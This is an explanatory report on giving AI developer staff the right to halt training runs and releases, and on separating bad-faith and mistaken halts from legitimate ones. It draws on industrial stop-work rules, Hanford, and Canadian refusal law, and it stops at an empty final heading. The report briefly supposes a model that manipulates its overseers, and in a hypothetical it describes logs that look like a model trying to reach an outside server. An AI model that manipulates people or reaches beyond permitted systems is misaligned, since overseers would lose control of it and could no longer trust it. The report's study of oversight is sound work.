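# Preventing Bad-Faith and Mistaken Safety Halts at AI Developers Without Deterring Legitimate Ones

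## What a halt right is and how it can be misused

A halt right is a standing permission to stop work on an AI system without asking anyone first. A halt is an order that stops a training run, an evaluation, internal use or a release until someone clears it to resume. A developer could give the right to a few named people or to its whole staff. Heavy industry has an older version, stop-work authority, under which any worker may stop a task they believe is dangerous.

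The argument for copying the halt right at AI developers is that junior technical staff will often see trouble with a model before anyone with the power to act does. But halts are expensive, and people can order them in bad faith or by honest mistake. A company could discourage unneeded halts by punishing whoever ordered them, but honest employees would then hesitate too, since nobody can be sure of being right. When legitimate halts never happen because people fear the consequences of being wrong or not being believed, the loss is usually called the chilling effect.

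### Early proposals for AI developers

Similar suggestions go back at least to 2023. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a forum post from March of that year, discussed labs that plan to build stronger AI in careful steps and to pause when the next step looks too dangerous. It argued that such a plan works only if everyone with real influence, including engineers, treats being ready to stop as a main part of the job. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for dealing with faults in models already in use, came closer to a halt right for staff. It lists sharing shutdown authority as one option for developers, and gives the example of the cord that any operator on a Toyota production line can pull to stop production.

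*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a much fuller version for an imagined US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work). Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk could stop a training run at once. The order would go through one designated contact, a role that rotates among senior staff. Whoever holds the role would not interact with the model during that time, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The person who ordered the halt might have to send the project's compliance and risk teams a written justification within the hour. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether training resumes.

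In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that the project might worry about sabotage "under the guise of safety concern", and offers a weaker alternative in which staff could only request a pause and a review team would decide quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the stronger right because it is faster, and nobody can rule out a hazard that becomes irreversible within hours or minutes. Any pause of more than an hour needs senior sign-off, which limits the damage from one dishonest halt but not the number of halts. Somebody could stop the run for 59 minutes every day without sign-off, though they would have to file a justification report each time.

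A halt right differs from the weaker powers that companies already give their staff. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) draws this distinction by asking every organisation that builds or uses frontier AI who inside it can stop a system, rather than only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. Its model is the rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A halt right also goes further than the right to refuse dangerous work because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, refusal releases one person from their own duties while everyone else's work continues.

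### What a halt involves and what it costs

Training a large model ties up thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the computing) for weeks. Stopping a run takes little time. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for stopping model workloads on its research machines, cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of the decision. Restarting is slower, and how much work must be repeated depends on the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of the training program from which the run can resume. Without checkpoints, a run stopped on its twentieth day would have to start over.

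Restarting a large training run can take about an hour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs that trained Beam, a large language model. The run broke down and recovered 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step, and the machines then needed most of another hour to return to full speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching full speed.

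A crash also wipes out whatever the machines have computed since the last save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations study of a smaller run on 504 GPUs, reports an average loss of 0.98 hours, while each save took 18 to 32 seconds. Engineers can choose the gap between saves with a standard formula, √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. With that run's M of 56.2 hours, the formula gives a save every 45 to 60 minutes. Someone who orders a halt can usually save first, so the halt destroys almost no work, unless the hazard is too urgent to let the run continue for another 30 seconds.

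*Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, estimates what failures cost in training Llama 3 405B, a model that Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs. With a save every 30 minutes, each failure meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average, and 419 failures wasted as much as $15 million of computing at Google's cloud prices. That comes to about $36,000 a failure, or a little under $9 per GPU-hour. At the same price, leaving all of the machines idle would cost about $143,000 an hour, $3.4 million a day and $48 million over two weeks. These estimates are high because they use rental prices, and because a developer would put at least some of the idle machines to other work. Even so, they show that the cost of idle machines soon far exceeds the small, fixed cost of restarting.

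Long halts cause problems that short ones do not. According to the March 2023 post, managers must either tell staff to do nothing, which demoralises them, or find them other work, which takes attention away from the danger. Employees who do not know the plan fear for their jobs, and those who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work at a rival. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company that expects a pause to anger its employees has a strong reason never to pause. Its recommended remedies include early warning, other projects and even several years of paid leave.

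A developer that halts can also lose ground to competitors. In July 2026, leaders of American AI companies were coming to believe that progress might soon require a slowdown but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training the following month, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

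Halting a release is simpler. The model already exists and the developer doesn't have to redo any computation, so nearly all of the cost comes from delay, as sales start later and some customers sign with competitors.

### Legitimate, mistaken, bad-faith and nuisance halts

Suppose an engineer reads the logs of a training run, finds what look like attempts by the model to reach a server outside the company, and halts the run. Two hours later, a colleague traces the requests to a badly configured test program. Her halt was mistaken because there was no hazard. It was still legitimate because she honestly believed there was one, and someone with the same information and training could reasonably have believed so too. The colleague's discovery doesn't change that, because whether a belief is reasonable depends on what people knew at the time.

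If the engineer had already known about the test program and halted the run to make it miss a deadline, the log and the wording of her order would have been the same. But it would have been a bad-faith halt, because she did not believe in the hazard she named and was after something else. If she had instead acted honestly, heard the explanation, and halted the run again the following week over the same log entries, the second halt would have been a nuisance halt. Nuisance halts can be sincere, but they come in a series and repeat a concern that colleagues have already examined and answered, without adding anything new.

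"Mistaken" describes how the hazard turned out, and "legitimate" describes the belief behind the order, which is why a halt can be both.

| What the person believed | Hazard real | Hazard absent or too small |
|---|---|---|
| Believed in the hazard, on reasonable grounds | Legitimate | Legitimate and mistaken |
| Believed in the hazard, on poor grounds | Careless but lucky | Careless and mistaken |
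| Did not believe in the hazard | Bad-faith, though it happens to help | Bad-faith and mistaken |

The case in the middle row is hard to write rules for. A person who sincerely halts a run because of a rumour is not acting in bad faith, but the halt is not legitimate either. Good-faith immunity, a promise that the company will not punish anyone for an honest halt even if it proves mistaken, would protect that person, but a rule that protects only reasonable belief would not.

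A company can place a halt in the table only by reviewing it after work has stopped. The reviewers must determine whether the hazard was real and, separately, how the person who ordered the halt behaved. They can often tell from logs and tests whether the model was dangerous, but much less easily what the person believed at the time.

### Three routes to misuse

The cases that follow are hypothetical. Two teams compete for the same machines. A member of the first team halts the second team's run, citing an odd test result, and the second team loses several days. The first team may get the idle GPUs, and if its own model is ready sooner, it may also get the release date and the resulting promotions. Getting the GPUs is plausible because developers do move machines between jobs. During Beam's 21.9-day run, the cluster spent 1.7 days on other purposes. Someone outside the company would see a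 late release at most, and could not tell a halt from an ordinary delay. A reviewer inside the company could learn who ordered the halt, when, and who used the machines afterwards. The strongest evidence of bad faith would be that the first team had seen a similar test result in its own run and had not halted it.

Rivalry does little to prove that a halt was called in bad faith. Members of a competing team understand the technology and have no stake in the project's success, so they may well notice a fault that the project's own staff have dismissed. A halt called by someone who wants a rival to fail is still in good faith if that person sincerely believes the rival's model is dangerous.

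A halt can also be staged for publicity. An employee might order one, knowing that managers will lift it by evening, and truthfully tell a reporter that safety staff have stopped the company's newest model. This helps anyone who wants outside pressure on the company, such as a campaigner for slower development or staff in a dispute with management. Managers can stage halts too, because a company that is behind schedule or short of money looks better if it presents the delay as caution. Outsiders could guess who benefits from the headline, but they would not have the test results behind the halt, which the company is likely to keep confidential. They therefore could not distinguish a staged halt from a sincere one ordered by somebody who feared that management would hide the problem.

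Open campaigning by AI researchers makes it harder to judge why someone called a halt. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. A forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, went further and proposed a pledge under which researchers would walk away from their work once enough colleagues at each lab had signed. Neither is a bad-faith halt, since the people behind them state their aims openly. But a signatory who later halts a run will come under suspicion, and the signature won't settle the question, because it is equally evidence of a wish to slow the company down and of a sincere belief that the models are dangerous.

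In the remaining route to misuse, one stubborn engineer halts a run over a concern, a review answers it, and the engineer keeps halting the run for the same reason. If each halt lasts an hour and each restart takes up to another hour, one halt a day uses up to a twelfth of the run's time. The engineer may gain delay, or concessions from managers who want the halts to end, though a sincere engineer gains only the feeling of having tried. Colleagues with new concerns lose too, because people who have answered the same alarm five times tend to respond more slowly to the next one. An outsider with access to the company's records could count the halts and check that the stated reason never changed. That wouldn't show whether the reviews had answered the concern well, because the records would look the same if the company had wrongly dismissed the engineer each time.

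### When a halt pays for the company

Suppose that a halt costs C and, if the hazard is real, prevents a loss L. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Without the halt the company expects to lose p × L. With it, the company pays C for certain. Halting therefore pays when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

Suppose C is $5 million, about a day and a half of idle time for the Llama machines at the prices above, and L is $500 million. The threshold is then 1%. A hundred halts at exactly that probability would cost $500 million and, on average, prevent one loss of $500 million, so the company would break even although 99 of the halts proved unneeded. At a probability of 3%, the same hundred halts would prevent $1.5 billion of losses on average, and 97 would still prove unneeded. A high share of mistaken halts is therefore not a sign of abuse. A developer whose staff were right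 nearly every time would have more reason to worry, because they may have let other hazards pass.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same inequality to explain why anxiety, pain and other bodily defences so often go off without cause. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms even when the defence is working normally. The share over a lifetime would be lower, because some noises are much more likely to be lions. The share of false alarms among halts would also be lower than the share at the threshold for halting, because some halts would respond to much stronger signs of danger.

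The formula also assumes that stopping the run would always prevent the loss. If it would do so only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. L is whatever the company counts as a loss, so it excludes harm to outsiders for which the company never pays. This makes the company's threshold higher than the one that would suit everybody else.

C grows with the length of the halt. At the Llama prices, stopping a run for an hour and taking another hour to restart it costs less than $300,000, which is worth paying to avert a $500 million loss if the probability of that loss is at least about 0.06%. A two-week halt, at $48 million, would require a probability of nearly 10%. An engineer's weak evidence can therefore justify stopping a run for an hour without justifying a two-week halt. This favours the arrangement in Hastings-Woodhouse, where anyone may start a pause but increasingly senior people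 must approve extending it.

Similar arithmetic helps distinguish a nuisance halt from a persistent warning. Suppose the hazard behind the original halt had a 2% probability, and the review would catch nine in ten real hazards and never raise a false alarm. If the reviewers find nothing, the probability falls to about 0.2%, and another $5 million halt on the same evidence is not worth its cost. If the review would catch only three in ten real hazards, a clean result lowers the probability only to 1.4%, and another halt is still worth it. The engineer who halts again may be disputing the quality of the review, so managers need to be able to defend their first answer before they call the repeat halt a nuisance.

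### When a halt pays for the person who orders it

The employee has different stakes. Let F be what he or she loses if the halt proves mistaken, which could be anything from a reprimand to a career, and let G be what he or she gains if it proves right. Halting is worthwhile for the employee only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + G).

If F and G are equal, the employee's threshold is 50%, while the company in the example wants a halt at 1%. The employee would therefore keep quiet about hazards with a probability between 1% and 50%, even though the company would want a halt. G would have to be 99 times F to bring the employee's threshold down to 1%.

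G is hard to raise because a successful halt may prevent the accident that would have proved it right, so the employee often gets no credit. F is hard to remove entirely because a promise of immunity binds managers but does little about colleagues who are angry that their project has stopped. If a company did reduce F to zero, the employee's threshold for halting would also be zero. Someone could then act on a one-in-a-million hunch and lose nothing, so nothing would restrain careless halts.

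Bad faith makes this worse, because the person gains from a halt whether or not the hazard is real. Suppose, again for illustration, that delaying a rival team is worth $50,000 to an employee who knows that the hazard is absent. Only an expected penalty above $50,000 will deter that employee. If G is also $50,000, and the company applies the same penalty to everyone whose halt proves mistaken, the threshold for honest employees returns to 50%. A penalty large enough to deter the bad-faith employee therefore also deters honest employees whose confidence falls below that threshold, while removing the penalty leaves the bad-faith employee undeterred.

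A company could punish dishonest halts but not mistaken ones, but the results would depend on how accurately reviewers can tell them apart afterward. If reviewers detect half of all bad-faith halts, the penalty has to exceed $100,000 to deter anyone. If they also wrongly find bad faith in 1% of honest mistaken halts, an honest employee faces an expected loss of about $1,000 for being wrong and will halt when the chance of a real hazard is about 2%, close to what the company wants. If that error rate is 10%, the expected loss is $10,000 and the threshold rises to 17%. These calculations assume that employees treat a small chance of ruin as no worse than its average cost, which few would. The thresholds also depend on the error rate employees believe in, not the true one. An engineer who has watched a colleague lose a job over an honest mistake may believe the rate is well above 10%, and will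 then not halt for a possible hazard that the company would have spent $5 million to check.

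## Stop-work rules at US offshore platforms and nuclear sites

Heavy industry tries to remove workers' fear of being wrong by promising not to punish them for stopping dangerous work. Two US federal rules require employers to make this promise, one for offshore oil and gas platforms and the other for the Department of Energy's nuclear sites and laboratories. Neither rule's stop-work clause mentions good faith, but both limit the kinds of danger that justify a halt, and the nuclear rule adds a condition on how workers use the power.

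### The offshore rule

The offshore rule, section 250.1930 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, dates from 2013. SEMS sets out the safety programme that every operator must have. The operator must give "all personnel", including contract workers, the authority to stop work. A contract welder can therefore stop a job run by the operator's most senior engineer.

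The worker may stop the job when there is an "imminent risk or danger", which the rule defines as anything in the workplace that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for honest error, but the authority applies when a danger "exists", so a strict reader could argue that the rule doesn't cover a worker who mistakenly believes there is one.

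Everyone who receives a stop-work order must comply immediately, so the worker who gives it doesn't have to win an argument first. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, because abandoning a task halfway can be dangerous, for instance if a load is left hanging from a crane.

After a stop, one person on the platform decides when work resumes. The operator gives this person "ultimate work authority" in advance, and everyone on board must know who it is. Work can restart once this person determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists", and the decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. The worker who called the stop has no say in the restart. The words "does not exist" cover mistaken halts, and the rule attaches no consequence to them.

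The rule also bans reprisals but provides no hearing or compensation for workers who suffer them. The regulator can fine an operator whose safety programme breaks the rules, or begin to disqualify it from operating.

### The Department of Energy rule

The nuclear rule, section 851.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), applies to the contractors that run Department of Energy sites. It has separate provisions for refusing a task and stopping work. Workers may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm to them and that there is too little time to get the hazard fixed through normal channels. This protects workers who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable.

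The clause on stopping work is worded differently, allowing workers to stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards". "Discover" suggests that the hazard has to be real. Another clause requires contractors to have procedures that let workers stop work on a reasonable belief, so in practice a mistaken halt should have the same protection as a mistaken refusal, though that depends on how well each contractor has written its procedures.

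Unlike the offshore rule, the nuclear rule requires workers to use their stop-work authority "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and to follow the procedures in the contractor's safety programme, which the Department of Energy approves. The regulation defines neither term. A contractor could invoke this condition against bad-faith and nuisance halts, but also against an honest worker who skipped a step in the procedure, and a worker who knows this may hesitate to stop work. The regulation's fines, of up to $121,876 per violation, fall on contractors, so any punishment of a worker for an irresponsible halt would have to come from the employer.

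### Company and trade guidance

Employers often promise more than the federal rules require. SnoPUD's *Stop Work Authority (SWA)* (2024), the policy of a public utility in Washington State, obliges employees and contractors to stop any task if they have "concerns or questions" about the control of its safety risks. The danger need not be imminent, and the listed reasons for stopping include not fully understanding the instructions. The policy rules out retribution but does not mention good faith or abuse. Work stays stopped until someone has "adequately addressed" the concern, but the policy does not specify who decides when that has happened.

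The *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* at Jefferson Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory, is also broader than the federal text because it applies whenever conditions "appear to pose a hazard". It opens with almost the same sentence as SnoPUD's policy, that no activity is so urgent or important that it justifies compromising safety standards. Employers probably copy much of this language from each other, so they may have given little thought to what it leaves out.

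NDSC's *Stop Work Authority*, a handout for supervisors to discuss with their crews, makes the broadest promise. It tells workers that "A gut feeling is enough to stop work" and "You cannot be wrong." Yet its list of things that undermine stop-work authority begins with employees who use it to get out of work they dislike. That warning is compatible with the promise, but if a gut feeling is enough, a supervisor has very little to check. NDSC's main safeguard is that the worker must explain the hazard after calling the stop, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to test without delaying the stop.

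NDSC also assures workers that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, gives them this right and that they will therefore face no retaliation. That assurance goes too far, according to *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health. Federal law protects workers who refuse their own dangerous tasks, but it doesn't give the same protection to those who stop other people's. Outside the sectors with special rules, workers who stop a colleague's work may have only their employer's promise to protect them from retaliation.

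Many workers seem to doubt that promise. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries, according to Safety+Health. Nearly all had a stop-work policy at their workplace, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment, and others feared that colleagues would shun them. Poll answers are only a rough guide to what workers would do on the job.

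Neither the poll nor the guidance gives a figure for how often stops prove unneeded or abusive, and the federal rules don't require employers to count such stops. Offshore operators must keep records of stop-work training, and Department of Energy contractors must record hazards, exposures and injuries. The written decisions to resume work offshore could provide some of the missing data, because whoever clears the restart has to determine whether the danger has passed or never existed. Counting those that found no danger had existed would show how many halts were mistaken, but not how many were dishonest.

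### Who decides whether a halt was honest

On offshore platforms, the person with ultimate work authority decides whether the danger was real, but no one is assigned to decide whether the worker believed it was. The nuclear rule leaves that question to each contractor's procedures, and the SnoPUD and NDSC guidance doesn't name anyone to decide.

When a stop-work rule doesn't say whether workers can be disciplined for abusing it, the employer decides first, using its ordinary power to discipline staff. A worker who thinks the punishment was a reprisal may then be able to complain to a government agency or a court, which will usually look mainly at why the employer acted and less at the worker's motives. Canadian law explicitly allows discipline for abuse once the worker's appeals are over.

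### The Hanford stop-work of 2016

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons and still stores 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. Most are old single-shell tanks, and 28 are newer double-shell tanks. In 2016, the contractor Washington River Protection Solutions (WRPS) managed all the tanks for the Department of Energy.

Workers had complained for decades that vapours from the tanks made them ill. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Progress on Actions Taken to Address Tank Vapor Concerns* (2017) describes a July 1987 incident in which three workers reported symptoms and two of them missed 7 and 13.5 weeks of work. Tests shortly afterwards found no significant vapours, but tests four and six days after the exposure found significant concentrations of ammonia. If someone had halted work that day, a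 quick review would have wrongly classed the halt as mistaken.

More than 50 workers sought medical examinations in the months before the 2016 stop-work, and nearly all were cleared to return to work, according to Geranios of the Associated Press. On 20 June, the Hanford Atomic Metal Trades Council, an umbrella group for 15 unions, sent WRPS a list of demands. The main demand was that everyone working inside the fences around the tanks breathe supplied air, usually from a bottle carried on the back. WRPS already required this at the single-shell tanks. It refused to extend the requirement to routine work at the double-shell tanks, arguing that no data supported doing so and that an independent panel had not recommended it.

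On 11 July the council's president, Dave Molnaa, ordered a stop to all tank work done without supplied air, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Union Group Calls Halt to Hanford Tank Work Without Respirators* (2016). WRPS disagreed with the order but honoured it. *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending July 15, 2016*, a note by two federal safety inspectors (Fox and Gutowski, 2016), recorded that management responded by requiring supplied air at all the double-shell tanks. Work continued that week under the new requirement. Because the order stopped only work without supplied air, it was much less disruptive than a halt to all tank work would have been.

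The order stood for 51 days, until WRPS and the council signed an agreement on 31 August after federal mediation. According to the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor, ending a stop-work at Hanford requires the consent of both the contractor and the union council, so WRPS could not have lifted the order alone. Offshore, someone chosen by the operator could have cleared the work the same day. Hanford's arrangement makes it harder for managers to dismiss a real hazard, but it would also give a union acting in bad faith strong leverage in bargaining.

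In the accounts by ExchangeMonitor and Geranios, WRPS disputed the evidence for the council's demand but did not accuse the council of bad faith. There were some grounds for suspicion, because the two sides were also arguing about pay. The council wanted crews to do the riskiest work at night or on weekends, when fewer people were on site, and WRPS agreed but did not want to pay overtime rates. The council had also been pressing its demands for three weeks, although stop-work power is meant mainly for hazards too urgent for normal channels. Accusing the council would probably have gained WRPS little, since WRPS needed its consent to lift the order.

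The union also had good reasons for its belief. The independent panel, which WRPS itself had commissioned, concluded in 2014 that the evidence "strongly suggests a causal link" between the vapours and workers' ill health, especially irritation of the upper airways. The panel attributed the symptoms to brief, intense exposures, according to The Synergist's *Brief, Intense Exposures to Blame for Workers' Health Symptoms at Hanford*.

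Later reviews disagreed about the size of the hazard. In November 2016, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington refused a request by Washington State, a plumbers' union and a campaign group for further protections, partly because there had been no vapour exposures since supplied air became mandatory. His *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motions for Preliminary Injunction and Defendants' Motions to Strike* nonetheless called the defendants' attempts to minimise workers' health claims "unpersuasive and belied by the record".

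The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, found little evidence of exposures above safety standards, according to WorkCompCentral's *NIOSH Finds Hanford Workers Skeptical About Exposure Levels*. This does not necessarily contradict the judge or the 2014 panel, because air samples can easily miss a short burst of vapour. The reviews support the union's belief that vapours had made people ill, but they don't establish whether routine work at the double-shell tanks required supplied air.

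Supplied air also had risks and costs. The breathing equipment is heavy, and in late 2017 nearly everyone at the tanks still had to wear it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Progress on Actions Taken to Address Tank Vapor Concerns* (2018) concluded that the requirement was "not risk-based", and managers acknowledged that it had led to more first-aid injuries. ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Worker Safety Injunction Hearing Set for This Morning* reported, citing the state's filings, that WRPS put the cost of supplied air under the proposed court order at $290 million. A halt that ends in a compromise can therefore keep causing injuries and expense long after work resumes.

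The August agreement tied any relaxation to tests of whether lighter respirators could filter the vapours. It also allowed for new engineering controls. The lawsuit's 2018 *Settlement Agreement* committed WRPS to having an independent expert, chosen by the union council, review whether those controls worked. This is a useful model for after-the-fact review where neither side trusts the other to judge the hazard.

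Narrower stops can end much faster. In August 2018, workers halted work at one group of Hanford tanks on a Friday because of a newly discovered hole, and most work resumed the following Monday, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Wrap Up* (2018). People can agree more easily on whether a particular fault is dangerous than on how much protection a whole site needs.

### The Torres case

At Hanford, a union president gave the order, so no single worker had to answer for it. Victor Torres did not have that protection when he objected to a job in April 2023. He was working for a contractor, W. G. Yates & Sons, on a processing plant at a rare-earth mine in California. His foreman told the crew to bring a pipe down from a high rack using a manlift, a machine for raising people. Torres thought the pipe might overload the lift and tip it over. The crew asked for a crane, the foreman refused,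 and Torres invoked his stop-work authority. By his account, the foreman replied that someone else would do the job and that Torres would be removed. Two other workers then brought the pipe down with the manlift. Three days later, Yates laid Torres off.

Torres complained to the federal mine safety agency, which asked for his temporary reinstatement. In *Order Granting Application for Temporary Reinstatement & Order Tolling Temporary Reinstatement*, Administrative Law Judge Manning did not have to decide whether the halt was honest, because Yates's managers testified that they had agreed with it and the agency had cited the company for the same use of the manlift. The two sides disputed why Torres had lost his job. Yates argued that the project was nearly finished and that he lacked the skills and tools for the remaining work. Torres pointed to the timing and testified that a colleague had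 heard a general foreman say that people involved in photographing the incident would be laid off.

At this early stage, the agency only had to show that the complaint was "not frivolously brought", and the judge could not weigh one side's witnesses against the other's. Evidence that managers knew about the halt and that the layoff came three days later was enough. This low standard lets workers get their jobs back quickly, before anyone has proved retaliation. But Manning suspended Torres's reinstatement after granting it, because Yates had shrunk from at least 800 workers on the site to about 22 and would have laid him off by then anyway. If the company hired again for his trade, it had to offer him the job first.

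Torres had also photographed the two workers on the manlift as evidence for his safety report. The site banned photography because its equipment was secret, and Yates had dismissed other people for breaking the ban. Torres's managers excused him because he had acted in the interest of safety and the pictures showed only the pipe. A less forgiving employer could have dismissed him for the photographs and denied that the halt was a reason. An employer could still do this under a good-faith immunity rule that covered the halt but not gathering evidence for it.

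Yates also moved Torres to different work the day after the halt. Torres took this as punishment, but a manager testified that it was meant to avoid conflict within the crew. Safety+Health quotes a corporate safety manager who recommends something similar for workers who remain uneasy after an investigation has found their job safe. A reviewer may have little besides the timing to tell whether such a transfer was meant to help the worker or punish them.

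Manning left the question of retaliation for a later hearing, where Torres would face a harder test. The mine safety commission has traditionally asked whether a halt was part of the reason for a dismissal. Since 2021, the federal appeals court that covers California has required proof that the worker would have kept the job if not for the halt, which is hard to show when the employer is laying off almost everyone.

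## The right to refuse dangerous work in Canada

Canadian federal law is much more specific than the US stop-work rules, which largely leave employers to decide when someone has misused a safety right. The *Canada Labour Code* (1985), which covers federally regulated industries such as banking, railways, airlines and ports, lets employees refuse dangerous work. A disputed refusal can go through four rounds of review, and the employer may punish someone for abusing the right only after the reviews are over.

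A refusal usually stops less work than a halt, but the difference shrinks when a whole crew refuses or when nobody else can do the job.

### From refusal to appeal

Under section 128, employees may refuse work if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that a machine, a place or an activity is dangerous. According to OHS Insider's *Is This a Valid Group Refusal of Dangerous Work*, the test is whether an ordinary worker with the same knowledge would share the fear. Saskatchewan and Quebec laws require only a sincere belief, according to HR Insider's *How to Tell the Difference Between a Proper & Improper Work Refusal*.

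Employees may not use the federal right if refusing would directly endanger someone else, or if the danger is a normal part of the job. On a moving ship or aircraft, the person in charge decides whether an employee may stop work. An AI developer that copied the "normal part of the job" exception would have to define it carefully, since some of its staff are paid to provoke dangerous behaviour from models in tests.

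An employee who refuses work must tell the employer the reason without delay. The employer must investigate immediately, with the employee present, and write a report. If the employer agrees that there is a danger, it must act to protect people. If the employer disagrees, the employee may keep refusing, and the dispute goes to the workplace's health and safety committee. Two members investigate, one chosen by the employees and one by the employer. They report to the employer, which may send them more information and ask them to reconsider before it decides.

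An employee who still disagrees can continue to refuse. The employer must then notify a federal official, the Head of Compliance and Enforcement, who investigates under section 129. The Head can decline to investigate if another legal procedure would suit the dispute better, if the matter is "trivial, frivolous or vexatious", or if the employee is continuing the refusal in bad faith. Once the Head declines, the employee loses the right to keep refusing.

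The Head must also check for other investigations of substantially the same issues at the same employer, and may rely on the findings of an earlier one. This lets the Head deal with nuisance refusals quickly, without deciding whether the employee is sincere. A reviewer at an AI developer could do the same with a halt that repeats a recently investigated concern.

If the Head does investigate, the employee may go on refusing until there is a decision. If the Head finds danger, the Head issues orders that the employer must carry out. A finding of no danger by this government official ends the right to refuse, although an employer's own finding never does. The employee then has ten days to appeal to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a federal labour tribunal. The appeal does not revive the right, so the employee may have to do the disputed work while the board considers whether it is dangerous.

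While the Head investigates, the employer can give the refused task to someone else who is qualified and knows about the refusal and the reasons for it, provided the employer has reasonable grounds to think the work is safe. The work can therefore continue during a long review. Halting a training run stops the work for everyone and leaves the machines idle, so an AI developer that let one employee's halt stand through several reviews would need to finish each review within hours.

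Colleagues whose work stops because of a refusal still receive their wages, normally until the end of the shift. After all reviews end, the employer may reclaim the money if the person who refused knew that nothing justified the refusal. Read literally, the clause applies to everyone who was paid for the idle time, so colleagues could have to repay wages because one person was dishonest. That might discourage bad-faith refusals through peer pressure, but it also gives colleagues a reason to talk an honest person out of refusing.

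### When the employer may punish

Section 147 of the Canada Labour Code forbids employers to dismiss, suspend, demote, fine or threaten employees for using their safety rights. Under section 147.1, an employer may discipline an employee who has "wilfully abused" the right to refuse, but only after the employee has exhausted all investigations and appeals. The employer must demonstrate the abuse and, if the employee asks for written reasons, provide them within fifteen working days.

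"Wilfully" covers people who know there is no danger, but not those who are sincere but careless. The code therefore makes it easier to end a refusal than to punish the person who refused. The Head can send someone back to work because the work is safe, without first deciding whether that person was honest.

A dispute at a port terminal in British Columbia tested the waiting rule. In December 2022 Nenad Habus, a first-aid attendant, refused to move two pallets of lubricants by forklift because the job would take him too far from the first-aid room. The next day managers gave him a refusal form, which he would not complete or sign. He also did not attend a meeting the employers' association had asked for. The association suspended him for three days and barred him from working at the terminal for a year. The Canada Industrial Relations Board ruled that this was an illegal reprisal, and Justice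 Laskin (2025), writing for the Federal Court of Appeal, upheld the ruling.

The employers objected that staff would be free to misbehave until the last appeal was over. Laskin answered that anyone who refuses in bad faith or deliberately obstructs the process can still be disciplined once it ends. In the meantime, the employer can investigate without the employee, and the Head can decline to pursue a bad-faith refusal. Habus had met his only duty at that stage by promptly giving his reasons. After a valid refusal, the employer must prove that any punishment was unconnected to it.

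The waiting rule does not protect everything a person does during a dispute. Laskin distinguished the case of a border agency employee who refused work and then behaved aggressively at a meeting with his manager. The courts had upheld discipline for that behaviour. Similarly, an AI developer could act at once against an employee who threatens a colleague after a halt, and decide later whether the halt was honest.

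The rule also protects only valid refusals, so an employer that thinks a refusal didn't meet the legal conditions can punish the employee immediately and argue later that the refusal wasn't protected. If the tribunal disagrees, the employer has committed a reprisal. That risk probably deters employers with weak cases, but an employee with a strong case may still be suspended for months.

### Ontario's rule

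Most workers in Ontario come under provincial law, which has a shorter procedure. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes a process that starts when a worker reports the refusal to a supervisor or employer. The employer investigates, and if the worker still has reasonable grounds to refuse, a government inspector decides whether the work is dangerous.

Ontario also bans reprisals, but its law has no equivalent of section 147.1. An employer that suspects abuse can dismiss the worker immediately and defend the decision before the Ontario Labour Relations Board, which asks whether the refusal was genuine. This is quicker than the federal procedure, but the employer acts on its suspicions before anyone neutral has examined them, and an honest worker who is dismissed has to fight the case without a job. OHS Insider's *Work Refusals* advises employers not to punish a worker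 on the spot, even when the refusal looks frivolous. It says they may punish a worker who continues to refuse after both the employer and the government have found the work safe.

In both systems, the investigation goes ahead whether or not the person who refused is ready for it, and a review of an AI halt should work the same way. The two systems also seem to disagree about cooperation. Lavecchia's *Employee Did Not Have Right to Delay Work Refusal Investigation* describes an Ontario case in which a prison officer refused work on a day when 50 colleagues had called in sick and a strike deadline was near. She wanted the investigation to wait until her preferred union representative could attend. The board held that she had no right to delay it, and rejected her complaint that the employer had threatened her with discipline. Habus, by contrast, didn't have to attend the investigation at all.

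### Refusals that failed

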